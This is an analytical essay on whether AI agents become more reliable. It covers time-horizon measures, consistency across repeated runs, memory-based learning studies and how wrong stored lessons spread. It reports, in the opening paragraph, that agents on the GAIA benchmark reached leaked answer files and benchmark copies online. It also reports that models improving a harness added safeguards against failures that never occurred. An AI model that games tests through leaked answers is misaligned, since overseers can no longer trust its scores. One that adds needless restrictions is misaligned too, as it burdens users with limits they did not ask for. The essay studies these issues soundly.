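An audit of the GAIA harness then found that agents could get access to the answers. A file in the task's folder contained the correct answer, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went directly to websites that host copies of the benchmark. The harness also lacked a component for reading Excel files, so agents failed every task that needed those files. Leaked answers and unreadable files can both make an agent look more consistent, because it succeeds or fails for the same reason every time. Princeton has fixed these problems, but the tracker still doesn't include the newest models, from Claude Opus 4.8 onwards.

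### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

The Princeton group tracks how scores change on a fixed set of tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, instead measures how long a task can be before an agent's success rate falls below a set level. Its current suite has about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR measures or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to that length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. Both horizons describe how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works.

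*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the two horizons grew at almost the same pace, doubling every 207 days at 50% and every 204 days at 80%. But the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a simple explanation for both facts. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If its 50% horizon is H, its chance of completing a task of length t is

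success = 0.5^(t/H)

To find the horizon for another success rate q, set the left side to q and solve for t:

horizon at q = H × ln q / ln 0.5

This gives horizons of 32% of H for an 80% success rate, 1.45% for 99% and 0.144% for 99.9%. If the chance of a fatal mistake per minute halves, H and every other horizon double, so the ratios between them don't change.

| 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a one-hour task |
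|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 hour 17 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 84% |
| 16 hours | 5 hours 9 minutes | 14 minutes | 96% |

Two people could use the same series of models and disagree about whether agents are becoming more reliable. One gives every model one-hour jobs and sees the failure rate fall from 50% to 4%. The other gives each new model the longest jobs it can sometimes manage, and half of those jobs fail with each model. Similarly, a team that gives a learning agent harder work as it improves may see no change in the failure rate, even though the agent has become more dependable at every job it had before.

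Agents handle tasks of a given length at high reliability later than at 50% reliability, and the delay depends on the pace of progress. If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon reaches any given length 1.6 doublings after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon 6.1 doublings after. With a doubling every seven months, the delays are about 11 months and three and a half years. METR (2026), in its January update, estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. If that pace held at every success rate, the delays would be about 5 and 18 months.

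### How well the simple model fits

The constant-rate model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasonably close to the measured 15. It is much less accurate for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest models with a published measurement. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of just under 12 hours, from which the constant-rate model predicts an 80% horizon of 3 hours 51 minutes. Figures in METR's (2026) March note on modelling choices imply that the 80% horizon was only a little over an hour.

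Much of the gap between Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons may come from the curve METR fits, rather than from capability growing faster than reliability. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. These failures flatten the curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. When METR recalculated the horizons as if the model had passed every one of these short tasks, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, dropped to nine hours. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

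The failures on short tasks still happened, and an owner would want to know about them. In one alternative fit, METR assumed that every agent fails at least one time in 200, however easy the task. If that assumption is right, no agent has a 99.9% horizon.

Ord himself has since abandoned the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve with one extra parameter, k:

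success = 0.5^((t/H)^k)

When k is 1, this is the constant-rate model. When k is below 1, the agent's risk of failing is highest at the start and falls as it works. Hamilton's estimates of k for AI agents cluster around 0.6 and changed little as the models improved. At 0.6, the 80% horizon is 15% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.09% of it. For Opus 4.6, this would mean an 80% horizon of 1 hour 49 minutes and a 99% horizon of 37 seconds, compared with 10 minutes under the constant-rate model.

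Nobody has measured a 99% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken ones could ruin the result. METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow a similar trend to the ones it measures. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

### What repeated runs add

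A curve fitted across many tasks can make an agent's failure rate appear to fall as a task goes on, even if the rate is constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour without failing, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks. It completes 81% of the easy two-hour tasks and 1% of the hard ones, for an average of 41%, although a single constant rate would predict 25%. The rate appears to fall only because nearly all the two-hour tasks the agent completes are easy.

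Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a task is exactly as hard as succeeding once at a similar task twice as long, so the horizon for two successes in a row should be half the ordinary one. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) used METR's published runs to estimate that, for the strongest models, this horizon is shorter by a factor of only about 1.3 to 1.4, rather than 2. Merlet Echavarría (2026), whose results Zhao quotes, found that the horizon for four successes in a row is shorter by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4, rather than the 4 that a constant rate would give.

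Agents therefore repeat their successes more often than the half-life picture implies. Zhao also cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in which all of an agent's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. METR describes a similar pattern for GPT-5 on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the tasks with mixed results, it would repeat at least 83% of its successes. That fits the 72% to 87% for Princeton's middle group, although the tasks and harnesses differed.

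It is less clear whether the failure rate rises or falls during a task. Zhao's estimates for five leading models in METR's older data are evidence against a falling rate. In the newer data, the answer depends on whether METR measured how long the tasks take people or only estimated it. The result also depends on the assumption that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which METR's data can't confirm. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation.

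### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

Agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability if that accuracy is below 100%. Rabanser and colleagues grant that perfect accuracy would make a separate measure of reliability redundant, just as a classifier that is never wrong cannot treat one group worse than another.

The tracker has a good example. Three of its agents have accuracies close to 50%:

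| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The agent that is most consistent on repeated requests is the most sensitive to rewording, and the least consistent is the least sensitive. Their accuracy would not have predicted this. The three agents with accuracies between 79% and 80% are much more alike, with outcome consistency between 0.81 and 0.87 and prompt robustness between 0.85 and 0.90. This gives some support to the objection, though their discrimination scores still range from 0.54 to 0.66.

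How soon the objection becomes right for a particular job depends on the failure curve. To complete one-hour tasks 99% of the time, an agent needs a 50% horizon of about 69 hours if its failure rate is constant, and about 1,160 hours if k is 0.6. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours and doubling every 89 days, the horizon would reach the first figure in about seven months and the second in about 19. Both are soon enough that the group's verdict on the objection, "practically vacuous", looks too strong for short, well-defined jobs, provided that the trend continues and that agents stop failing at trivial tasks. The verdict holds up better for long or open-ended work, where people are likely to keep giving agents harder jobs as they improve.

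The agents in Princeton's middle group would repeat about 81% of their successes, and the four strongest about 94%, even though none of them carries anything over from one task to the next. A learning agent whose consistency improves by less than this difference may have gained less from its notes than it would have from a better model.

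## Whether learning agents make fewer errors and repeat their successes

To test directly whether learning makes an agent more reliable, researchers can keep the model fixed and change only what the agent remembers. Several groups have run parts of this test, with mixed results. The improvements they found are much smaller than those Anthropic's customers report.

### What a sound test needs

Suppose a company wants to know whether its customer-service agent becomes more dependable as it takes notes. It could proceed as follows:

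1. Set aside 100 test tasks, including some that the agent already does well, and run the stateless agent on each of them five times.
2. Let the agent work through a separate series of tasks and take notes. Save a copy of its memory store after 50, 100, 200 and 400 tasks.
3. Run every test task five times from each saved copy, and discard any notes the agent writes during these runs.
4. Repeat the learning, both in the same order and in shuffled orders.
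5. Have the agent redo tasks that it completed early in the series, and count how many it now fails.
6. Record how much damage each failure does.

Running an agent five times from one saved copy shows how dependable that deployed agent is, while repeating the learning shows how much depends on which notes the agent happened to write. Suppose half of all learning histories produce a note that makes the agent always succeed on some task, and the other half produce a misleading note that makes it always fail. An agent tested with any one set of saved notes looks perfectly consistent on that task, but the chance that five separately trained copies all succeed is 0.5^5, or about 3%. A company that has already trained its agent can test the notes it has, but one still choosing a learning method needs to know how often the method produces good notes.

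Regressions also need to be compared with the stateless agent's, because agents sometimes fail tasks they have done before even if they have learned nothing in between. After completing a task, the strongest agents in the Princeton study failed it on the next attempt about one time in 16. If such an agent redid 100 tasks it had completed once, it would fail about six of them by chance, so only failures beyond that number count against learning.

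The damage done by each failure matters because learning could make failures rarer but worse. For example, an agent might learn that quickly approving refunds closes most tickets, and then approve a few very large refunds that it should have denied.

An experiment by Qin and colleagues suggests that studies of learning agents should also include irrelevant memories as a control. Before a series of energy-forecasting problems, they gave fresh agents written summaries of earlier experiments from the same series, summaries from an unrelated series, or no summaries. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the irrelevant summaries improved the final scores about as much as the relevant ones did. If an agent scores higher with memory than without it, that doesn't necessarily mean it learned anything about the tasks.

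### How many runs it takes

*One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) shows how easily chance can look like an effect of memory. It tested a small Gemma 4 coding agent with and without a reminder of its last finding, which the agent would otherwise forget when its context window filled up. This is memory within a task, but the same statistical problem applies to memory across tasks. In the first 48 tasks, the agent succeeded 29 times with the reminder and 25 times without it. In the next 50, it succeeded 18 times with the reminder and 23 times without it, bringing the totals to 47 and 48.

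When the researchers ran the agent twice without the reminder, 19% of tasks changed outcome. A flip rate f corresponds to an outcome consistency of 1 − 2f, so this agent's consistency was about 0.62. The flip rate also determines roughly how large an effect an experiment can detect:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(f / n)

Here n is the number of paired runs, and the factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With f = 0.19 and n = 98, the smallest detectable difference is about 12 percentage points. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 1,650 pairs, such as 330 tasks with five runs each. Many of the reported gains from memory systems are only a few points.

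Repeated runs also allow a finer comparison. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a paired statistical test to compare the number of successes on each task under two settings. The test can detect an improvement from one success in three runs to two, even though the agent still doesn't succeed every time.

### Counting regressions

In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to counting regressions directly. They had Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, work through past issues from a software repository in chronological order. They then froze its memory store and had it attempt a later issue from the same repository three times. They also blocked sites that might contain the answer. With open web access, the agent solved 93% of the tasks without any memory, often by finding the real fixes online.

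The test covered five memory systems and two groups of tasks: 133 that the stateless agent had usually failed in earlier runs, and 50 that it had usually solved. "Rescue" is the rate at which the agent failed without memory but succeeded with it, and "harm" is the reverse. These are averages over the five systems:

| Tasks | Earlier issues in memory | Success without memory | Success with memory | Rescue | Harm |
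|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 133 usually failed | Related only | 35.3% | 39.9% | 11.7% | 7.1% |
| 133 usually failed | Related and unrelated | 35.3% | 38.8% | 11.5% | 8.0% |
| 50 usually solved | Related only | 94.0% | 94.9% | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| 50 usually solved | Related and unrelated | 94.0% | 93.5% | 3.2% | 3.7% |

Memory helped with the difficult tasks but made almost no difference to the ones the agent already did well. Adding unrelated issues to the history raised harm and left rescue almost unchanged. This is worrying for agents that do varied work, since their memory will fill up with lessons that don't apply to the next task. The effect is small, though, as the drop from 94.9% to 93.5% on the 50 easier tasks amounts to about 10 runs out of 750.

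The harm figures also include chance failures. The paper appears to compare every run without memory with every run with it, because the percentages for the 50 easier tasks are all multiples of 1/450 (50 tasks with nine pairs of runs each). Under that method, a memory that had no effect would still produce some harm, because the agent sometimes succeeds in one run and fails in another. The paper's counts of tasks that the stateless agent always solved or always failed imply that 30 to 36 of the 133 difficult tasks had mixed results. A memory with no effect would therefore produce a harm score of about 7.5% to 9% on the difficult tasks, as much as the real systems did. The same calculation for the 50 easier tasks gives anything up to 6%.

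Chen and colleagues therefore also inspected failures by hand, using the 76 tasks that the stateless agent had solved in all three runs. They found 115 failures in which memory had visibly shaped the wrong decision, most often because the agent had applied an old fix to the wrong component or stage. That is about 3.4% of the five systems' 3,420 runs on these tasks. These failures are better evidence of real regressions than the harm scores are, although a few of those runs might have failed anyway.

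### Different runs, different lessons

The three runs in that experiment shared one memory store, so the experiment didn't measure how much the stores themselves vary. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested this by repeating the whole learning process three times. They used AWM and ReasoningBank with GPT-5-mini on three sets of web tasks, and told the model whether each attempt had succeeded so it didn't have to grade itself.

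The spread in overall scores between runs was larger with memory in 17 of 24 comparisons, which covered two memory methods on 12 groups of tasks. It was smaller in five and the same in two. On GitLab tasks, for example, the gap between the best and worst run was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

Three runs give a very rough estimate of spread. Even if memory had no effect on spread, the standard deviation would rise by more than 50% in about seven of 24 comparisons. Ye and colleagues saw such a rise in 11. Overall, the standard deviation rose in 17 comparisons and fell in five. Chance alone would rarely produce that split if the comparisons were independent, but they aren't fully independent because the two methods share the same baseline runs.

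It makes sense that memory increases the spread between runs. Without memory, an agent's luck on one task has no effect on the next, so good and bad luck mostly cancel out over 180 GitLab tasks. An agent with memory can draw a lesson from early luck that affects many later tasks, so the luck no longer cancels out. If outcomes on the GitLab tasks were still independent, the standard deviation of 3.3 points with ReasoningBank would imply an outcome consistency of only about 0.2, compared with about 0.7 without memory. More likely, whole groups of tasks now succeed or fail together, depending on what the agent learned in that run.

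Task order mattered even more. In WebArena's usual order, ReasoningBank raised average success from 54.8% to 56.3%, a gain that was not statistically significant, but in shuffled orders it lowered success by 4.5 points. AWM scored 54.1% in the usual order and 49.1% in one of the shuffled orders.

Easy tasks tend to come first in the usual order. In two of the task sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted, the stateless agent's success rate started at around 75% and fell below 40% after task 150. An agent that starts with easy tasks can learn from successes before it faces difficult ones, but real customers don't arrange their requests this way. However, ReasoningBank was much less sensitive to task order on VisualWebArena, a related benchmark with more visual tasks.

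Ye and colleagues don't report pass^3 for the learning agents, because each run has its own memory. The figure would still be useful to anyone who wants to know before training how reliable an agent will be, since it would give the chance that three separately trained copies all complete the same task.

### Cases where agents repeated their successes more often

Bi, Hu and Nasir (2025), in *Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents*, report an improvement in repeatability. They work for Altrina, a company that makes web agents. Their system stores what happened after each action, and retrieves those records when the agent sees a similar page and has a similar goal. They ran 112 tasks on copies of common websites five times each, with five different models. These are the averages over the models:

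| Measure | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 40.3% | 44.1% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs | 53.7% | 55.7% |
| Success rate on those tasks ("reliability") | 74.5% | 79.0% |

The success rate is roughly the product of the other two figures. About 60% of its rise therefore came from the agent succeeding more often on tasks it could already do sometimes, and the rest came from solving new ones. This pattern is consistent with memory making agents more dependable.

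The company's measure still differs considerably from pass^5. If all the tasks the agent could solve were equally difficult for it, a 79% success rate would mean that it passed only 31% of them five times in a row. If it were perfectly consistent on some and unreliable on others, the figure could be much higher. The researchers had the five runs needed to calculate pass^5 but don't report it. They also don't state which tasks the stored records came from, or whether all five runs used the same records. If the agent had already practised the test tasks, the result shows that it repeats familiar work more reliably, but is weaker evidence that what it learned transfers to new work.

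*Magnolia* (2026), which describes a chemistry agent with lasting memory, gives a clearer but much smaller example. The agent had to find which part of a peptide was allowed to move in a simulation, a detail specific to one research project. With memory, it answered correctly in all five runs, three with a DeepSeek model and two with Kimi. Without memory, it was right in one of eight runs, and several runs ended without an answer. This case is about as favourable to memory as possible, since the store contained the deciding fact. The replays also showed that a wrong fact in the store carries through to the agent's work. They covered only four tasks, and the paper presents them as case studies.

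Overall error rates can move either way on broader tests. On 301 GAIA questions, the method proposed in *XferAgent* (2026) cut GPT-5.6 Luna's failure rate from about 52% to 48%, but every competing memory method tested raised it. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), which stores lessons as small sets of added weights, reports that failures on a series of 165 GAIA tasks fell from 63.6% to 47.3% using lessons from only three tasks. Such a large effect from so few tasks suggests that the lessons taught general habits, or how to work within the harness, more than facts about particular questions. Neither result shows how likely an agent is to repeat a success.

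### IBM's scenario test

IBM makes a stronger claim about consistency for ALTK-Evolve, its system that extracts tips from an agent's past work. IBM reports that the tips raised scenario completion on AppWorld by 8.9 points overall and 14.2 points on the hardest tasks, and that agents became "less 'flaky'". A scenario is typically three similar tasks, and it counts only if the agent completes all of them. IBM ran the test itself, and its announcement doesn't give the starting scores or the change in single-task completion.

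*Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026), the underlying research, reports both. It tested GPT-4.1 on tasks that had not contributed any tips. Its best result for scenarios is larger than the one in the announcement, so the two probably come from different versions or settings. The counts below are the whole numbers that fit the paper's percentages.

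| | Without tips | With tips |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks completed | 117 of 168 (69.6%) | 123 of 168 (73.2%) |
| All scenarios completed | 28 of 56 (50.0%) | 36 of 56 (64.3%) |
| Hardest tasks completed | 34 of 63 (54.0%) | 37 of 63 (58.7%) |
| Hardest scenarios completed | 4 of 21 (19.0%) | 10 of 21 (47.6%) |

With tips, the agent completed only six more tasks but eight more scenarios, because its failures were concentrated in fewer scenarios. It failed 51 tasks across 28 scenarios without tips, and 45 tasks across 20 scenarios with them. This moved it towards the pattern of agent B in the first section, whose owner knows which tasks to send to a person.

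But the result is based on a small number of scenarios. If IBM's announcement used the same 56 scenarios, its 8.9 points amount to five scenarios, and its 14.2 points amount to three of the 21 hardest. The paper's figures also seem to come from a single run of each task, so they can't show whether the agent would complete the same scenarios again.

Small changes in setup also made a large difference. When Fang and colleagues used the same kind of tips but a simpler way of choosing which ones to show the agent, it completed one more task but four fewer scenarios. On both measures, the agent did worse with tips from only the three most similar past tasks than with no tips. Choosing the best of several setups after seeing the test results tends to overstate the gain.

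The researchers also had the agent redo the tasks it had learned from. It had completed all 36 easy tasks in the training set without tips, but completed 34 with them. Fang and colleagues suggest that unnecessary advice can interfere slightly with tasks the agent already does perfectly. That is plausible, but two failures in one run could easily be due to chance.

### When nobody resets the session

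Besides notes, some agents keep the same conversation, files and half-finished work from one task to the next, including the results of earlier mistakes. Romain Froger and colleagues tested such agents in *No Reset*, a 2026 paper under review for a machine-learning conference. They joined tasks from GAIA2, a test for general assistants, and SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, into continuous sequences. According to Voss's summary of their results in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (2026), agents that did well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable as files, context and errors built up.

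Froger and colleagues then trained agents with sequential reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent for one task at a time, so the agent never has to deal with how its work on one task affects the next. In the sequential version, the agent practises on a series of tasks, and its earlier actions change the conditions for later ones. According to Voss, this made agents more reliable in continuous sessions and also helped with types of task not covered in training. Voss's article gives no effect sizes, so it is evidence that the training helped but not of how much.

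Research on robots shows a similar effect. *CRONOS* (2026) compared robot controllers trained with frequent scene resets to controllers trained for longer stretches between resets, testing both on four tasks in a row. The two groups did about equally well on the first task. On the second, one controller succeeded 40% of the time when trained with longer stretches and 26% with shorter ones, and the difference was even larger by the fourth task. Robots that move objects have different problems from language agents, but in both cases training on isolated tasks leaves out the conditions that earlier tasks create.

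Resetting does not always help, however. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested agents on long data-analysis sessions and reset the environment once partway through. The reset helped on tasks where the agent had been doing badly and hurt on tasks where it had been doing well. Some of that pattern would appear by chance, because unusually good or bad results tend to be followed by more average ones, but a reset also plausibly discards useful work along with the errors. Agents also took fewer steps per request as sessions went on, by 4.3 on average. Greater efficiency may explain some of this drop, but the researchers suggest that the agents were also checking less, which makes early errors harder to catch.

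The machine-learning agents tested by Qin and colleagues also kept their whole session, and the effect on their final solutions depended on the model. With its history, Sonnet 4.6 scored 7.6 points higher on average than without it, and did better on about 67% of tasks. Opus 5 scored 0.9 points lower with its history and did better on only 34% of tasks. Opus 5 scored much higher than Sonnet 4.6 without history, so it had less to gain from experience.

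### What Anthropic's customers report

Companies that use learning agents report much larger improvements. In *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic's announcement of memory for agents that run on its platform, the Japanese online retailer Rakuten reports 97% fewer first-pass errors, 27% lower cost and 34% lower latency. The announcement gives the 97% figure both in its own text and in a customer's quotation, though some accounts put the drop in errors at 90%.

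Anthropic doesn't define a first-pass error or say what Rakuten compared the new figure with. The baseline could be the same agent without memory, the same agent in its first week, or an older system with a different model. The announcement doesn't give the number of tasks, the period or the mix of work either. A 97% reduction could mean errors fell from 33 to one, or from 3,300 to 100. The quotation refers to "mistakes the system has already learned to avoid". If Rakuten counted only those kinds of mistake, the figure would leave out any new kinds.

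If the claim covers all errors, the gain in reliability would be large. For an agent that originally made errors on 20% of tasks, a 97% reduction would leave errors on 0.6%. Its pass^5 would then have to be at least 97%, because an agent that almost never fails must also be consistent. This is possible for narrow, repetitive work, but outsiders can't check it from the published figures.

Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, reports that its agents' completion rates rose about sixfold in its tests with "dreaming", according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). Dreaming is Anthropic's name for a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and reorganises the memory store. A completion rate can't exceed 100%, so Harvey's agents must have started at about 17% or lower. A sixfold rise could be from 2% to 12%, which would leave 88% of tasks unfinished, or from 16% to 96%,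 which would leave 4%.

The lessons included workarounds for particular file types and patterns specific to certain tools. A few recurring technical problems may therefore have stopped most of the jobs, and a handful of notes about them could then have a very large effect. This would fit the results from CL-Bench, where experience helped most when something specific recurred. It would not mean that the agents became six times better at legal work. Anthropic doesn't state whether the agents already had ordinary memory before dreaming, how many tasks Harvey tested, whether the agents had practised on those same tasks, or whether a completed document also had to be correct. Neither company reports how often its agent succeeds again on a task it has already done.

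### How much of the test exists

Researchers have tried most parts of the sound test, but in separate studies:

| Study | Repeated runs | Task orders | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Three complete learning runs | Usual order and two shuffled ones | Not counted |
| Chen and colleagues | Three from each frozen store | Chronological only | Counted against a stateless agent |
| Bi and colleagues | Five | Not reported | Not counted |
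| Fang and colleagues | Apparently one | Tips extracted before the test | Old tasks repeated once |
| Qin and colleagues | Three for one agent, one for the other four | One | Not counted |
| Asawa and colleagues (CL-Bench) | Five with memory, one without | Partly shuffled | Not counted |

All six papers compare the same agent with and without memory. None reports pass^k for both versions, repeats a fixed set of tests at several points as the agent's memory grows, or records how serious the failures are. The central claim, that an agent becomes more reliable as it gains experience, therefore remains largely untested.

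Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. With 100 test tasks, five runs of each, four saved stores and three learning histories, the experiment needs 6,000 test runs with memory. The stateless runs and the learning itself add 1,700. Gloaguen and colleagues measured a cost of $0.37 to $1.51 per run for coding agents, which would put the total at roughly $3,000 to $12,000, not counting the retests of old tasks. The experiment could detect a change of about 4.5 percentage points in the success rate at each point in the series. If results differed greatly between learning histories, it could detect only larger changes.

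## How a wrong lesson spreads to later tasks

Unlike a stateless agent, which doesn't carry mistakes into later tasks, a learning agent can store a mistake, repeat it on similar tasks and then learn it again from those repetitions.

### One mistake in the loop

The bookshop agent from earlier counted seven March orders from Norway because it looked at only the first of three pages of results. Suppose the grader overlooks the "page 1 of 3" and marks the run a success. The model then writes a lesson: filter by country and count the rows on the screen.

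In July the manager asks about returns from Denmark. The request resembles the old one, so the harness retrieves the lesson, and the agent again counts only the first page. The grader misses the same detail and accepts the answer. The store now holds two apparent successes, from different countries and tables, that support the same method. A later consolidation might merge them into a general rule for counting records.

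The second success is not independent evidence for the lesson, because the agent got it by following the lesson and the same grader approved it. *Hippo* (2026), a paper on a memory system for agents, warns that retrieval can repeatedly present a flawed lesson as a "trusted precedent".

Deleting the lesson may not solve the problem either. The store may still hold the trajectory of the Danish task, and a model that reads it could derive the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this "error reproduction" in *More Memory, Worse Agents*.

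### What share of lessons is wrong

Suppose an agent succeeds on a share p of its tasks. A judge accepts a share a of the true successes and a share b of the failures, and the system learns only from runs that the judge accepts. Good lessons then enter the store at a rate of pa per task and bad ones at a rate of (1 − p)b, so

share of bad lessons = (1 − p)b / (pa + (1 − p)b)

With p = 0.7 and a = 0.95, 12% of lessons are bad if the judge accepts 30% of failures, and 2% if it accepts 5%. The share also depends heavily on how hard the tasks are:

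| Success rate p | No judge | Judge accepts 30% of failures | Judge accepts 5% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 30% | 12% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 24% | 5% |
| 30% | 70% | 42% | 11% |

An agent therefore gets its worst lessons from the tasks where it most needs help. Bad lessons can also lead to more bad lessons. If they lower the agent's success rate from 70% to 60%, bad lessons rise from 12% to 17% of those the lenient judge accepts.

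Accepting failed runs harms the store of lessons more than rejecting successful ones. If the stricter judge accepted only 60% of successful runs instead of 95%, the agent would collect fewer lessons, but the share of bad lessons would rise only from 2% to 3%.

Real judges can mark many failed runs as successes. On WebArena's shopping tasks, ReasoningBank's judge agreed with the benchmark's own scoring 72.7% of the time, and the agent succeeded on about half the tasks. If the judge was equally likely to be wrong about a success and a failure, about 27% of the lessons ReasoningBank drew from supposed successes came from failed runs.

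ReasoningBank also learns from failures, so it can wrongly warn the agent against something that worked. If the agent succeeds in 70% of runs, and 95% of successes and 30% of failures are labelled as successes, then about 14% of the runs labelled as failures are actually successes. *Lessons from Luck* (2026), a study of whether lessons carry chance results into later decisions, cites a related problem. Models that were improving an agent's harness added safeguards against failures that had never happened, partly because their instructions were written as if something had failed.

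The formula is too optimistic because it assumes that every true success produces a good lesson. If all the Norwegian orders had fitted on one page, the agent would have given the right answer and still learned the wrong method. If a tenth of true successes teach something wrong, the share of bad lessons rises from 12% to 21% with the lenient judge and from 2% to 12% with the strict one. Even with a judge that never mistook a failure for a success, 10% of lessons would be bad. The formula also doesn't account for useful steps that a failed run may contain.

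### Why retrying doesn't fix a stored error

Suppose customers report every failure, and the agent then retries the task once. If it fails at random on 20% of attempts, it fails both times on 4% of tasks.

Suppose the agent learns enough to stop failing at random but picks up a wrong rule that makes it fail the same 10% of tasks every time. Retrying those tasks doesn't help, because the agent applies the same rule again.

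| | Random failures | One wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the first try | 20% | 10% |
| Errors after one retry | 4% | 10% |
| pass^5 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Outcome consistency C | 0.36 | 1 |

The first-try error rate halves, and pass^5 and outcome consistency improve greatly. But the share of customers who never get a correct result more than doubles. As with agents A and B in the first section, the better choice depends on whether failed tasks are retried or passed to a person.

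Stored errors are also harder to notice when nobody reports failures. An owner might run each task five times and investigate whenever the answers differ. An agent that fails at random on 20% of attempts fails all five times on only about one task in 3,000, so the owner would rarely miss a problem. The agent with the wrong rule fails all five times on one task in ten. It may give the same wrong answer each time, in which case the owner would not investigate.

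Real agents fall between these cases. Even without memory, agents tend to fail on particular tasks rather than at random, and those with memory don't always follow their stored rules. But the example shows why a lower error rate and higher consistency don't guarantee a better service.

### How closely agents follow their own records

The loop is dangerous only if agents copy what they retrieve, and Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that they often do. One of the three agents they tested wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, another planned a car's path over the next few seconds, and the third identified attacks in network traffic. The agents' memories held past tasks and outputs, but no lessons drawn from them. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the new output resembled the old one.

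The researchers ran each agent on a long series of tasks with four different rules for adding to the store:

| What the store adds | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing after the initial examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a model accepts | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

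The figures are success rates. Adding every run to the initial examples lowered success on hospital records and driving. On driving, even adding only the runs a model selected lowered success.

To isolate the effect of errors, Xiong and colleagues repeated the driving test with the same retrieved tasks but replaced the agent's stored paths with correct ones. The agent did better immediately. When the store kept every run or only those a model accepted, its advantage over the ordinary agent grew over the series. When the store kept runs selected using known answers, the ordinary agent gradually caught up. This is fairly direct evidence that errors in a store cause further errors.

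A store can help even when most of its records are wrong, although it would probably help more without the errors. In the hospital results, when a model selected the runs, the agent answered about 750 of 2,392 questions correctly but added about 1,780 records to its store, so at least 58% of the added records must have been wrong. The only check was the agent's own signal that it had finished. Yet its success rate was almost twice its rate with the initial examples alone. A larger store is more likely to contain a close match, and a program that gives a wrong answer may still contain useful code.

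Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 followed stored driving records in a similar way. The strictest selection rule used the correct answers, which an agent usually doesn't have in real use.

### Lessons that produce other lessons

A bad lesson can also affect the lessons an agent writes later. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an agent worked through the same 50 command-line tasks in each of five rounds. After each round, the model could see the existing skills as it wrote new ones, and the system kept every skill.

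| Round | Skills in the store | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start, with hand-written skills | 3 | 46% |
| 1 | 35 | 48% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% |

In round 3, the model wrote a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in git, a system programmers use to track changes to code. In round 4, it drew on that skill to write two more for related operations. After the researchers deleted the original skill, the two later ones remained, and the agent still failed four of seven git tasks in a separate test.

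Shang and colleagues then tried to repair the final store. Success had fallen by 12.3 points since round 3. Deleting the eight skills they had identified as the sources of harm recovered 1.7 of those points, and also deleting everything derived from those skills recovered 6.7 in total. They conclude that the contamination is "structurally irreversible".

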